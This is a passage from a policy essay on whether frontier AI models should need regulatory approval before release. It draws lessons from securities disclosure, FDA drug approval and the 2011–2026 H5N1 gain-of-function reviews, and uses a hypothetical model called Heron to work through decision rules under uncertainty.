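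Hilke's theory suggests why results from securities may not carry over to AI. He expects quality standards to work best when people want much the same thing and sellers can't disclose the important information effectively. Investors want different things, and some would willingly gamble on Apple at 100 times earnings. Almost nobody wants an attack on a hospital, though people disagree about how much risk to accept for a useful model. Effective disclosure is also harder for Heron, because a detailed account of its hacking ability could help attackers.

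His results give less reason to think an official could make the judgment well. State officials had decades of experience and could see from later prices how their decisions had turned out, yet they chose almost at random. AI reviewers would have less experience to learn from. But picking good investments means predicting which companies will do better than other investors expect, and an AI reviewer wouldn't have to do that. Some wrong refusals are also easier to justify for AI models than for shares. Buyers of a wrongly approved share can lose what they paid, but a wrongly approved model could cause damage far greater than what its customers spent on it.

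Supporters of disclosure can reply that it also informs people other than customers. Hospitals that learn about Heron's abilities can repair their software sooner. Rival developers can copy a safeguard or point out a weak test, although they may also learn which abilities they need to match. State AI laws that require published risk assessments rely partly on such readers. Disclosure does help them, but a hospital can protect itself only against dangers it understands and has the money to address.

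Courts are the most promising of these other readers, because Agrawal found that fraud liability worked in Maine without prior review. Investors there could complain that a seller had deceived them, but the hospital's complaint would be that a developer had released a dangerous model, which a truthful report wouldn't make safer. The report could still help the hospital sue for negligence by showing that the developer knew about the risk. The threat of such a lawsuit might make developers more careful, but mainly about harms they can afford to pay for.

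An insurer could read the report and refuse to cover the developer, or demand better safeguards first. Either step would stop a release only if the law required insurance, and the insurer would care mainly about losses it might have to pay. Like a government reviewer, it would also have no record of past disasters from which to estimate the risk. Unless the law sets a fixed trigger, a regulator who reads the report must still decide how dangerous Heron is before ordering the developer not to release it.

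## Drug approval and the proposal to copy it for frontier AI

Under American drug law, a regulator decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell, and the company must pay for the evidence. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license the most capable AI models in a similar way. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted a presidential adviser who wanted new models "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release. The order that followed in June kept testing voluntary, though Just Security argues that a compulsory system would also need the order's government benchmark for hacking ability.

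### From the 1938 law to the 1962 law

Until 1938, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against a drug only once it was on the market, and only if it was adulterated or mislabelled. It could not stop a company from selling a drug merely because it was dangerous. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but *Certified Safe* recounts that nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths about a month later. An American Medical Association laboratory then found that it contained a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, including children.

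Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But the agency had only 60 days to refuse, and it couldn't demand proof that the drug worked. Then thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. Most cases were abroad because the FDA had refused to approve the drug. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials (controlled tests on people) to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

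A company now starts by testing a new compound on animals. If the FDA agrees, the company gives the drug to healthy volunteers to look for basic toxicity, and then to patients to find out whether it works and what side effects it has. The company and the agency settle on an "end point", the result that will count as success, such as survival or something that shows up sooner, like a smaller tumour. The agency sees the results at about the same time as the company does. The company then submits a huge file of results, and a team of FDA experts has six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug.

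That team does everything the reviewer could do with Heron's file, including checking the records, asking whether the trials support the company's claims, and reaching its own conclusion on the risk. It also weighs the risk against the benefit, so it may approve a cancer drug that can damage the heart. The SEC's staff can make a mining company disclose that nobody has tested the ground for ore, whereas the FDA can, in effect, make a drug company do the missing tests.

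### What makes approval work for drugs

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a company to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the company may take that step. This definition excludes a law that only makes developers report their test results, because it gives the regulator no veto, and a licence that a company can get without experiments, because it produces no data.

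Together, the two powers change how companies behave. A drug company tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers. It also has reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because most of its profit comes from its newest products and it will soon need approval for another. This second incentive would probably be strong for AI developers too, because they replace their models much faster than drug companies replace their drugs.

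Carpenter and Ezell then identify the conditions that approval regulation needs to work, and find that frontier AI fits nearly all of them poorly.

A drug is an identifiable product because patients take the same molecule that the company tested. This lets the FDA pool the experience of thousands of patients. An AI model can change after the test, through further training or through software that connects it to new tools, and it's unclear how much change would make it a new product that needs a new approval. A drug that fails its trials also does little harm in storage, but someone could steal the weights of a refused model and use it. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should begin before the developer trains the model.

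Regulators also know what drugs tend to do wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have spent decades learning how to detect liver damage, how often it occurs and what happens to the patients. Trials are usually large enough for statisticians to estimate the probability of such harms. Nobody has comparable figures for the harm that follows from releasing a model with new abilities. This may be a case of Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921 as uncertainty that can't be measured with probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell write that nobody knows whether people can assign probabilities to AI risk that are good enough to base regulation on.

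Even a perfect method for assigning probabilities would cover only the harms somebody had thought of. Carpenter and Ezell point to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. In a stress test, a bank or lender works out whether it would survive a hypothetical disaster. The tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Red teaming, in which testers attack an AI model to find its flaws, has the same weakness because testers look for the harms they already fear.

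The FDA can usually tell whether a company has run a trial, because the company has to register the drug and because hospitals, doctors and outside statisticians take part. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers, and outsiders may never learn how many tests it ran or which results it left out. Government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but no comparable workforce monitors AI developers. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to keep their commitments once it has approved a drug and given up its veto. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that after five years the makers had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

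Researchers also can't run a trial of a catastrophe. They can give a risky drug to 20 volunteers and stop when one falls ill, but they can't let 20 criminals use an AI system to attack a country's power grid. Merlin Stein, who studied the FDA for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, favours FDA-style oversight of AI. But he conceded to Hendrix (2023), in *An FDA for AI?*, that the FDA's model works mainly for risks that clinical trials can clearly discover.

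Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this is an "impossibility result". The conditions may not exist yet, but policy could help create them. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and much of the science it depends on developed alongside it. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies renting out the computers could probably detect it, which would make secret development harder. Countries also don't always compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA, but many observers now think they are stricter.

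The weakness of this gradual approach, as Carpenter and Ezell recognize, is that the worst harms may be hard to recover from. Congress was able to fix the law after the poisoned medicine of 1937 and again after thalidomide. A country might not be able to do the same after the kind of harm from frontier AI that worries people most.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the strongest case that nobody can supply the missing probabilities, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster who estimates the risk that AI will cause human extinction has only three ways to justify the number to a sceptic.

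One way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction is to count similar cases in the past, as a car insurer does. There are none, and the proposed substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, are very weak evidence about whether people will lose control of a machine. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how an asteroid's size relates to how often one hits the Earth, but nobody has such a theory for technological progress and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In a tournament held in late 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events, spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards,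 a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

A forecaster's record also does little to show whether their estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

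Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such risk estimates, because officials couldn't justify them to the people affected. Governments should instead choose policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies shouldn't also make sense if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because their argument gives a government no reason to think the risk is small.

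Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies less well to a single release than to the future of AI as a whole. Heron's reviewer needs to know how much this model would add to the danger of a serious cyberattack, not the probability of extinction by 2100. She can at least compare the model with older ones and measure how much it helps people break into a copy of a hospital's network. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think people can usefully forecast measurable things, such as a model's performance on a particular test. But she would still need the kind of judgment they distrust to get from a measured ability to the chance of a national disaster.

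### Making developers produce the evidence

Defenders of approval regulation reply differently, arguing that the evidence is missing because nobody has had to produce it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes this argument from the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The poisoned medicine of 1937 fits her account well. The test that would have revealed the poison already existed, and a laboratory ran it soon after the first deaths. Massengill hadn't run the test because it could sell the medicine without doing so.

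If this is right, critics who say that reviewers lack evidence about frontier AI have the order backwards, because the approval requirement comes first and leads developers to produce the evidence. In the same interview with Hendrix, Stein's co-author Connor Dunlop complained that British officials had obtained early access to AI models but had to look for the dangers themselves. Under an approval rule, the developer would have to show that the model was safe, and doubt would count against approval. AI Now also wants evidence of benefits. A regulator can't judge whether a risk is worth taking if all it knows about the benefits comes from advertising.

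The argument is weaker for AI harms that nobody knows how to test for. In 1937 chemists already knew how to test a liquid for poison. A developer that stands to lose billions will certainly pay people to look for a way to test for a particular harm from AI, but they may not find one. AI Now thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on, because identifying every possible harm of a general-purpose model in advance may be intractable.

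A government could also require the tests without deciding whether the model can be released. This form of disclosure would produce some of the same evidence, but no one could reject weak evidence. If Heron's developer only has to report a test, it can choose an easy one. A reviewer who can block sales until the evidence is good enough will get better tests. So Kapczynski's argument supports adequacy review backed by a power to delay, but doesn't by itself show that the reviewer should have the final say on how much risk is acceptable.

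*Certified Safe* outlines a possible approval system for AI. The system borrows more from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies new aircraft designs, than from the FDA. A developer that plans to train a model using more than a certain amount of computing power first has to apply for permission. The application describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow during training, and shows that the developer has the agreed protections against theft and accidents.

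While the model is in training, the regulator lists specific requirements for release, and for each one the developer proposes an experiment to show that the model meets it. For Heron, one requirement might be that the model doesn't enable people without hacking experience to break into a hospital's network. The developer might propose to give 200 volunteers a replica of such a network, let half of them use Heron, and compare the two groups' results. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them. If Heron meets every requirement, the developer receives a document stating how it may release the model and what it must keep monitoring afterwards.

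This arrangement moves the risk judgment earlier, to when somebody decides that 200 volunteers are enough and how much better the group with Heron can do before the model fails. Once the list exists, the regulator only has to decide whether the results satisfy it, which looks more like verification. Setting the criteria before anyone knows the result helps because the developer can't then argue that a bad score doesn't matter, and the regulator can't invent a new objection to a company it dislikes.

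*Certified Safe* lists five main obstacles to its scheme. One is that a developer might use an uncertified model inside the company, where no regulator would see it. Two others are writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments for them, and the paper urges governments and companies to start on both at once. The scheme therefore assumes that people will find tests good enough to show whether a model meets the requirements.

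### How a test can replace an estimate

Suppose that releasing Heron would bring benefits worth $10 billion, mostly because hospitals and other organizations would use it to repair their software. Suppose also that the release might cause a single catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that refusing it would bring neither the benefits nor the catastrophe. On average the release does more good than harm as long as the probability of the catastrophe stays below the break-even point:

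$10 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 1 per cent

After talking to every expert she can find, the reviewer will say only that the probability lies between 0.01 and 5 per cent. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the $1 trillion, is then between $0.1 billion and $50 billion. She can't decide, because the release is an excellent idea at the low end of that range and a terrible one at the high end.

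Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls a range like this "bounded uncertainty" and shows that it needn't prevent a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials can adopt it without knowing more. The range is a problem for Heron's reviewer only because it includes the break-even point.

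Now suppose the developer can run a test, and experts agree that if Heron passes, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.1 per cent. The expected loss is then at most $1 billion, a tenth of the benefit, so the reviewer can approve the release without knowing how far below 0.1 per cent the true probability is. If Heron fails, the probability may still be 1 per cent or lower, but she can ask the developer to add safeguards and try again.

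Drug trials do produce limits of this kind. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because a trial of this size would miss a problem that common only about 5 per cent of the time. Three thousand failed attempts to attack something with Heron wouldn't justify the same confidence, because attackers will look for methods the testers didn't try, whereas later patients are roughly like those in the trial.

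The test would have to miss very few dangerous models. Suppose the 5 per cent figure applies if Heron has a certain dangerous ability, and the 0.01 per cent figure applies if it doesn't. To keep the overall probability at or below 0.1 per cent, the chance that Heron has the ability despite passing must be no more than about 1.8 per cent, which is (0.1 − 0.01) ÷ (5 − 0.01). If the reviewer initially thought Heron was as likely to have the ability as not, the test would have to catch at least 98 of every 100 models that have it. The developer couldn't measure this directly, because nobody has a hundred models capable of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The developer would have to show that the test works on weaker models or on simulated tasks, and then argue that it would work on Heron too.

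If no such test exists, the reviewer still has only her original range, but she can try to reduce the possible loss. Suppose the developer offered Heron only to a few hundred organizations that defend computer networks. This might bring benefits of $1 billion and limit the damage to $10 billion. The break-even probability would then be 10 per cent, which is above the top of her range. She could therefore approve the limited release without a new test, provided she was confident that the damage would stay within that limit.

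She could also wait for better evidence. Sunstein quotes federal guidance, in force until 2023, that suggested officials consider deferring a decision when they lacked data but warned that delay has costs. If waiting seems unlikely to help, she'll need a rule for deciding under uncertainty.

### Rules for deciding without a probability

American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1981. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), this method misses risks whose probabilities officials can't quantify, and decision theorists haven't agreed on how to handle uncertain catastrophes.

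The reviewer could keep using expected values by filling in the missing probability with a neutral guess, but guesses that look equally neutral can lead to opposite decisions. Under an old principle, people who have no reason to favour one possibility over another should treat them all as equally likely. If the reviewer treats every probability between 0.01 and 5 per cent as equally likely, the average is about 2.5 per cent and the expected loss is $25 billion, so she refuses. But she could just as well treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, so that a probability between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1 per cent. The average then falls to about 0.8 per cent and the expected loss to $8 billion, so she approves. This supports Sunstein's verdict that the principle is essentially arbitrary.

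The reviewer could instead follow the maximin rule, which means ignoring probabilities and choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. In the example, the worst outcome of refusing is losing $10 billion in benefits, while the worst outcome of approving is a $1 trillion catastrophe. Under this rule she would refuse, even after Heron had passed the test, because the catastrophe would still be possible.

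| What the reviewer knows or assumes | Expected loss | Expected-value rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability between 0.01% and 5% | $0.1 billion to $50 billion | No answer | Refuse |
| Same range, every value equally likely | About $25 billion | Refuse | Refuse |
| Same range, every order of magnitude equally likely | About $8 billion | Approve | Refuse |
| Heron passes a test that caps the probability at 0.1% | At most $1 billion | Approve | Refuse |

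Sunstein takes the worst-case rule seriously and discusses a defence of it by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who built on the work of John Rawls. Gardiner imagines a choice between an option that brings you either $100 or a bullet and one that brings you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, risking the bullet for an extra $50 seems foolish. Gardiner would follow the rule only when people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they give up by playing safe, and the worst outcome is both unacceptable and realistic.

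Sunstein replies that people rarely care so little about what they give up. If avoiding a possible catastrophe costs a dollar, everyone should pay it, and no theory is necessary. But eliminating the worst risks from AI might mean losing enormous gains in health, safety and income, and it might create new dangers that are just as uncertain. He adds that earlier writers used the rule against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

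Economists also often object that the worst-case rule suits only people with an infinite fear of risk. Sunstein rejects this objection when nobody can assign probabilities, because people then have no small probability to fear unreasonably. But he thinks such cases are rare, and accepts that the objection has force when officials know the worst case is unlikely. The reviewer is in that position once Heron has passed the test, so she should then drop the rule even if she found it attractive before.

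Sunstein prefers to ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the others, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both roughly without any probabilities. Heron's worst outcome is a hundred times larger than its benefit, so without a test there is a reasonable case for refusing it. The case is stronger if an older model already provides $9 billion of the $10 billion in benefits, since a refusal would then cost only $1 billion. It is weaker if Heron might also prevent a catastrophe, for instance by finding a flaw that attackers would otherwise use to shut down a power grid. Sunstein leaves the problem open, and describes the end of his paper as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

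The precautionary principle is less precise. Under its strong form, officials should restrict anything that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it's safe. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, a Cato Institute essay, Sunstein objected that this forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. The principle forbids releasing Heron if it might cause an attack on a hospital, but also forbids withholding it if it might help hospitals prevent one. People who apply the principle usually notice only one of these dangers. Carpenter and Ezell warn against a similar mistake. They argue that being able to imagine AI ending the world doesn't justify the most restrictive response, and that officials should also consider what people would do to protect themselves.

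When the FDA reviews a drug, it considers what patients would lose without it, and it routinely approves products that will harm some of them. Drug approval therefore does not follow the strong precautionary principle, though people sometimes think it does because the company has to prove its case.

A reviewer who only checks disclosure doesn't have to choose among these rules, but the developer still has to choose one when it decides whether to release the model.

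### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

An agency can err by approving a dangerous model, which may lead to a disaster, or by refusing a safe one, which deprives people of its benefits. In the Heron example, the disaster costs a hundred times as much as a mistaken refusal, but refusal can still do more harm than approval. Suppose the agency reviews 100 models like Heron, each with a true catastrophe probability of 0.1 per cent. Since one catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, refusing them all would avoid an expected loss of $100 billion, but it would also give up $1 trillion in benefits.

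Officials may still refuse too often because they want to avoid blame, as Mahoney and Mei suspected in the case of Kansas. This is the main argument of *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), an essay by opponents of AI licensing. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but didn't approve it for high blood pressure or angina, a type of chest pain, until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It calls the people who die while waiting for a treatment an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can name them or hold an official responsible for their deaths.

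But patients sometimes do know what a refusal has denied them. The same essay describes how more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 for access to experimental AIDS drugs. They knew they were ill and which drugs they couldn't get. Officials can also win praise for refusing. AI Now credits the FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide with shaping the public's view of the agency and helping to justify its wider powers. So the bias towards refusal is probably real, but it depends on whether the people who lose from a refusal can see what they have lost.

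Most people who would have benefited from Heron would never know it. But its developer would know, and a company with billions of dollars at stake can complain much more effectively than AIDS patients could in 1988. Officials may also get less blame for wrongly approving a model than for wrongly approving a drug. Doctors can often trace an injury to a pill, but after a cyberattack investigators may never find out which model the attackers used, or whether they used one at all. Officials reviewing AI models might therefore face more pressure to approve them than FDA officials face to approve drugs. But fear of a catastrophe that people could trace to a particular model could still make officials reject too many models.

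The opponents of licensing also argue that drug-style review is far too slow for AI. They point out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. The comparison exaggerates the time officials need, because those years include the research and the trials, and the FDA's final review takes less than a year. Still, Carpenter and Ezell agree that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments the regulator requires rather than from its decision. If Heron earned its $10 billion evenly over the 12 months before a better model replaced it, a six-month delay for required tests would cost its developer $5 billion.

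Clear procedures can limit how far the fear of blame affects a decision. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes FDA-style approval but grants that it makes officials decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks and gives companies due process. A developer would have strong reason to challenge a refusal. But if attackers might one day use an approved model to shut down a hospital, its patients wouldn't know they had reason to challenge the approval, so the law would have to let someone else do it for them.

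## The bird flu papers: a board that had to judge a severe and unmeasured risk

The FDA can usually look at trial results before it decides. In 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts who advise the US government on biological research that others could misuse, had to judge the risk of a pandemic without comparable evidence. It was reviewing two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. Two research teams had produced altered versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The papers might help health officials recognise a dangerous virus in the wild, but might also help somebody make one.

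### The two votes

Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had sent his paper to Nature, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had sent his to Science. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both studies. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, gives his account in *H5N1*. White House security staff saw the papers and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board how someone could misuse the findings, whether the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks, and how much the journals should print. The board was making a risk judgment from the start. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board could only advise, because it had no legal power over the journals.

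In December 2011, after hundreds of hours of closed discussion, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The journals' editors were willing to consider the recommendation if the government found a way to give the full details to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them.

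Pressure to publish everything grew over the next two months. After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication, as *One Study, Two Paths* recounts. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and the government asked the board to look again.

The board met on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members read the new versions, questioned the authors, heard unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

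NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains both sides of the split. The majority thought that neither paper would help anyone cause harm in the near future, because the altered viruses did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They expected the findings to help officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States withheld some.

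The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling" for an attacker. In their view, his altered virus spread through the air and appeared as deadly as the natural strain. They also doubted the benefits, because health officials had no system that could spot a highly transmissible flu before it spread, and watching for these mutations might distract them from more important ones. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because his team had used a less virulent virus.

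### What changed between the votes

The board said new information had changed its "risk-benefit calculation", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Some of it was about the virus. One author explained that the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died from it. New data on viruses in nature also made the mutations seem more relevant to tracking wild strains.

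Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave a different explanation to *One Study, Two Paths*. He said that redaction, the compromise the board had recommended in December, had turned out to be unworkable because no good international system existed for passing on the details and no agency wanted to run one. The board's later review, *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (NSABB, 2012), confirms that members asked about such a system in March and learned that the government was still looking for one.

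This can't explain the whole reversal. In December the board had concluded that the benefits of full publication did not justify the risks. If members had still believed that in March, losing the compromise would have been a reason to recommend against publishing at all, which is what the six dissenters did with Fouchier's paper. The other twelve must have come to think the paper was less dangerous or more useful, or adopted a more permissive standard.

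The board's standard may have shifted a little between the two reviews, although it used the same two written guides in both. In December it seems to have asked whether the benefits justified the risks. In March it wrote that it favoured open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create "a significant and near-term risk", or unless the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. A paper that did slightly more harm than good over twenty years would fail the December test but could pass the March one.

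Michael Osterholm, a flu expert who voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's, blamed the board's decision on how officials had chosen the evidence. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* quotes his letter to NIH, in which he wrote that its staff had designed the agenda "to produce the outcome that occurred". He complained, for example, that the board heard how useful the findings would be for tracking the virus but received no briefing on the state of tracking efforts, according to CTV News. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson, the NIH official who answered him, said he had misunderstood some points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

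The letters don't show who was right, but NIH did have a conflict of interest. It had funded the research, its staff planned the meeting, and the director of the funding institute joined the debate as a non-voting member. Ehrlich wanted to replace the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget and could call its own meetings. Reviewers of an AI model would need similar protection if they could see only the evidence its developer chose to show them.

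### Impossible, unstable or without a standard

The dissenters distinguished between the two papers and gave their reasons, comparing how dangerous the viruses were and how soon someone could use the results. This suggests that at least some people can judge a risk like this. Unanimity alone is weaker evidence, since the board had also been unanimous in December.

The board's reversal also doesn't show that its members' judgment was unstable, because they had learned relevant new information. Heron's reviewer should likewise change her mind if she learns that the developer tested the model without one of its tools. But members also disagreed after hearing the same evidence. On Fouchier's paper, two voting members picked at random would have disagreed 47 per cent of the time. That is nearly twice the rate among ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, although the board's figure comes from one hard case.

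Part of the disagreement was about how deadly the altered virus was, a factual question that more experiments could in principle have resolved, at some risk. The rest was about how soon somebody might misuse the paper and how much danger was acceptable. The board's review concluded that assessments like these "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments."

The same review tried to define which H5N1 findings might need restricted publication, and listed four signs:

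- The research produces a strain that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines and other countermeasures are inadequate.
- Somebody could misuse the findings with little extra information and with skills and materials that are easy to get.

NSABB then said that a paper might not need to show all four signs and that one sign might outweigh the rest, so two members could agree about every sign and still vote differently. This supports the view that experts can make such judgments but had no agreed threshold for turning them into a decision.

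Later events wouldn't necessarily show which side was right, because even a bad decision about a rare disaster usually turns out fine.

### The attempt to measure the risk

In 2014 several government laboratories reported safety failures, including one in which the deadly H5N1 virus contaminated samples of a milder flu. Scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group urged researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. A rival group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka replied that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. It added that "risk-benefit analyses are difficult to assess accurately", because nobody can foresee what research will find.

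But if the risk is that hard to judge, researchers can't be confident that the work is safe either.

In October 2014 the government paused funding for research likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. People often call this **gain-of-function** research, although the term can cover any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. NIH then commissioned a risk and benefit assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, as well as a separate ethical analysis.

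Gryphon divided its eight-month study into laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. For accidents, it planned to model the probability and consequences of the events that could lead to an outbreak, as its lead investigator explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2015). A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this kind of calculation works. Suppose a laboratory exposes a worker to a natural virus once every ten years, one exposure in 100 causes an infection, and one infection in 20 starts an outbreak. The yearly probability of an outbreak is then:

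0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

If an altered virus is twice as likely to spread from an infected worker, the probability rises to 1 in 10,000. Even if the exposure figure were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the altered virus would still be twice as risky as the natural one, because the error affects both calculations equally.

Gryphon relied on comparisons of this kind, estimating how much riskier the altered viruses were than natural ones, as Casagrande (2016) explains in a summary. It could not give reliable absolute figures because too much basic information about laboratory accidents was missing, though researchers could in principle have collected it. A comparison can show which experiments or precautions matter most, but not whether a virus is safe enough to study. A virus twice as risky as a natural one may still be safe enough, or the natural one may already be too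 dangerous.

Gryphon could produce only a "semi-quantitative" assessment of deliberate misuse. A laboratory can count its accidents, but it can't count the people who would like to start a pandemic or predict which of them would succeed. The gap was awkward because misuse had been the board's main reason for recommending redaction in 2011, with accidents secondary. Reviewers of Heron would face the same gap even if they measured how much the model helps volunteers, as researchers have done in trials of AI help with biology.

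The assessment was also hard for outsiders to check, because it ran to about a thousand pages and people had less than a month to comment before the board's January 2016 meeting. Klotz's *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) therefore covered only the chapter on accidents.

### From case-by-case review to a ban

After receiving the assessment, the board proposed extra review for research if people could "reasonably" anticipate that it would create a pathogen both highly contagious and highly dangerous to people. Some researchers objected that nobody can know a pathogen's properties before making it. Epstein answers that officials have to anticipate them anyway, since it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether it should have gone ahead.

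The health department adopted a version of this proposal in December 2017 and ended its part of the funding pause. When an agency wanted to fund a project, a group above it would review the project and could block the funding. The group considered eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. None had a numerical threshold. Under the White House guidance, a project had to satisfy all eight, but the health department only promised to "consider" them, which seems to allow strength on one criterion to make up for weakness on another.

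The criterion about a credible source could settle some cases without an estimate of how likely an accident is. If a virus would almost certainly never arise outside the laboratory, studying it offers little protection against a future pandemic, while an accident could start one. Reviewers can therefore refuse to fund its creation. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and criticises the government for leaving it out of its 2024 policy, which still required reviewers to find that the benefits justified the risks.

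Reviewers judged only four projects under the 2017 framework in about seven years. They approved two with changes, approved only the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff at research institutions, 63 of 361 said their institution did research that might create such pathogens. Some respondents may have misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant research may never have reached the reviewers. The framework relied on someone to recognise that a project needed review, much as NeurIPS relied on its reviewers to flag papers.

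In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", and agencies suspended projects that might qualify. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) replaced the 2024 rules. The new policy prohibits federal funding for research that could make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". An independent body reviews borderline projects and advises the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable, on whether they fall outside the ban.

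The policy also adds some verification. Researchers must state in writing whether the ban might apply to their work, their institutions must certify that the application is truthful, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements saying a project is not covered. People who fail to recognise and report dangerous research can lose federal funding for up to five years. These measures should catch some of the projects that escaped review under the 2017 framework.

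Officials applying the ban still have to judge risk. They must decide which consequences would be "significant" and, under a footnote, weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long supported stricter rules, complained that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, as 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Other experts argue in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

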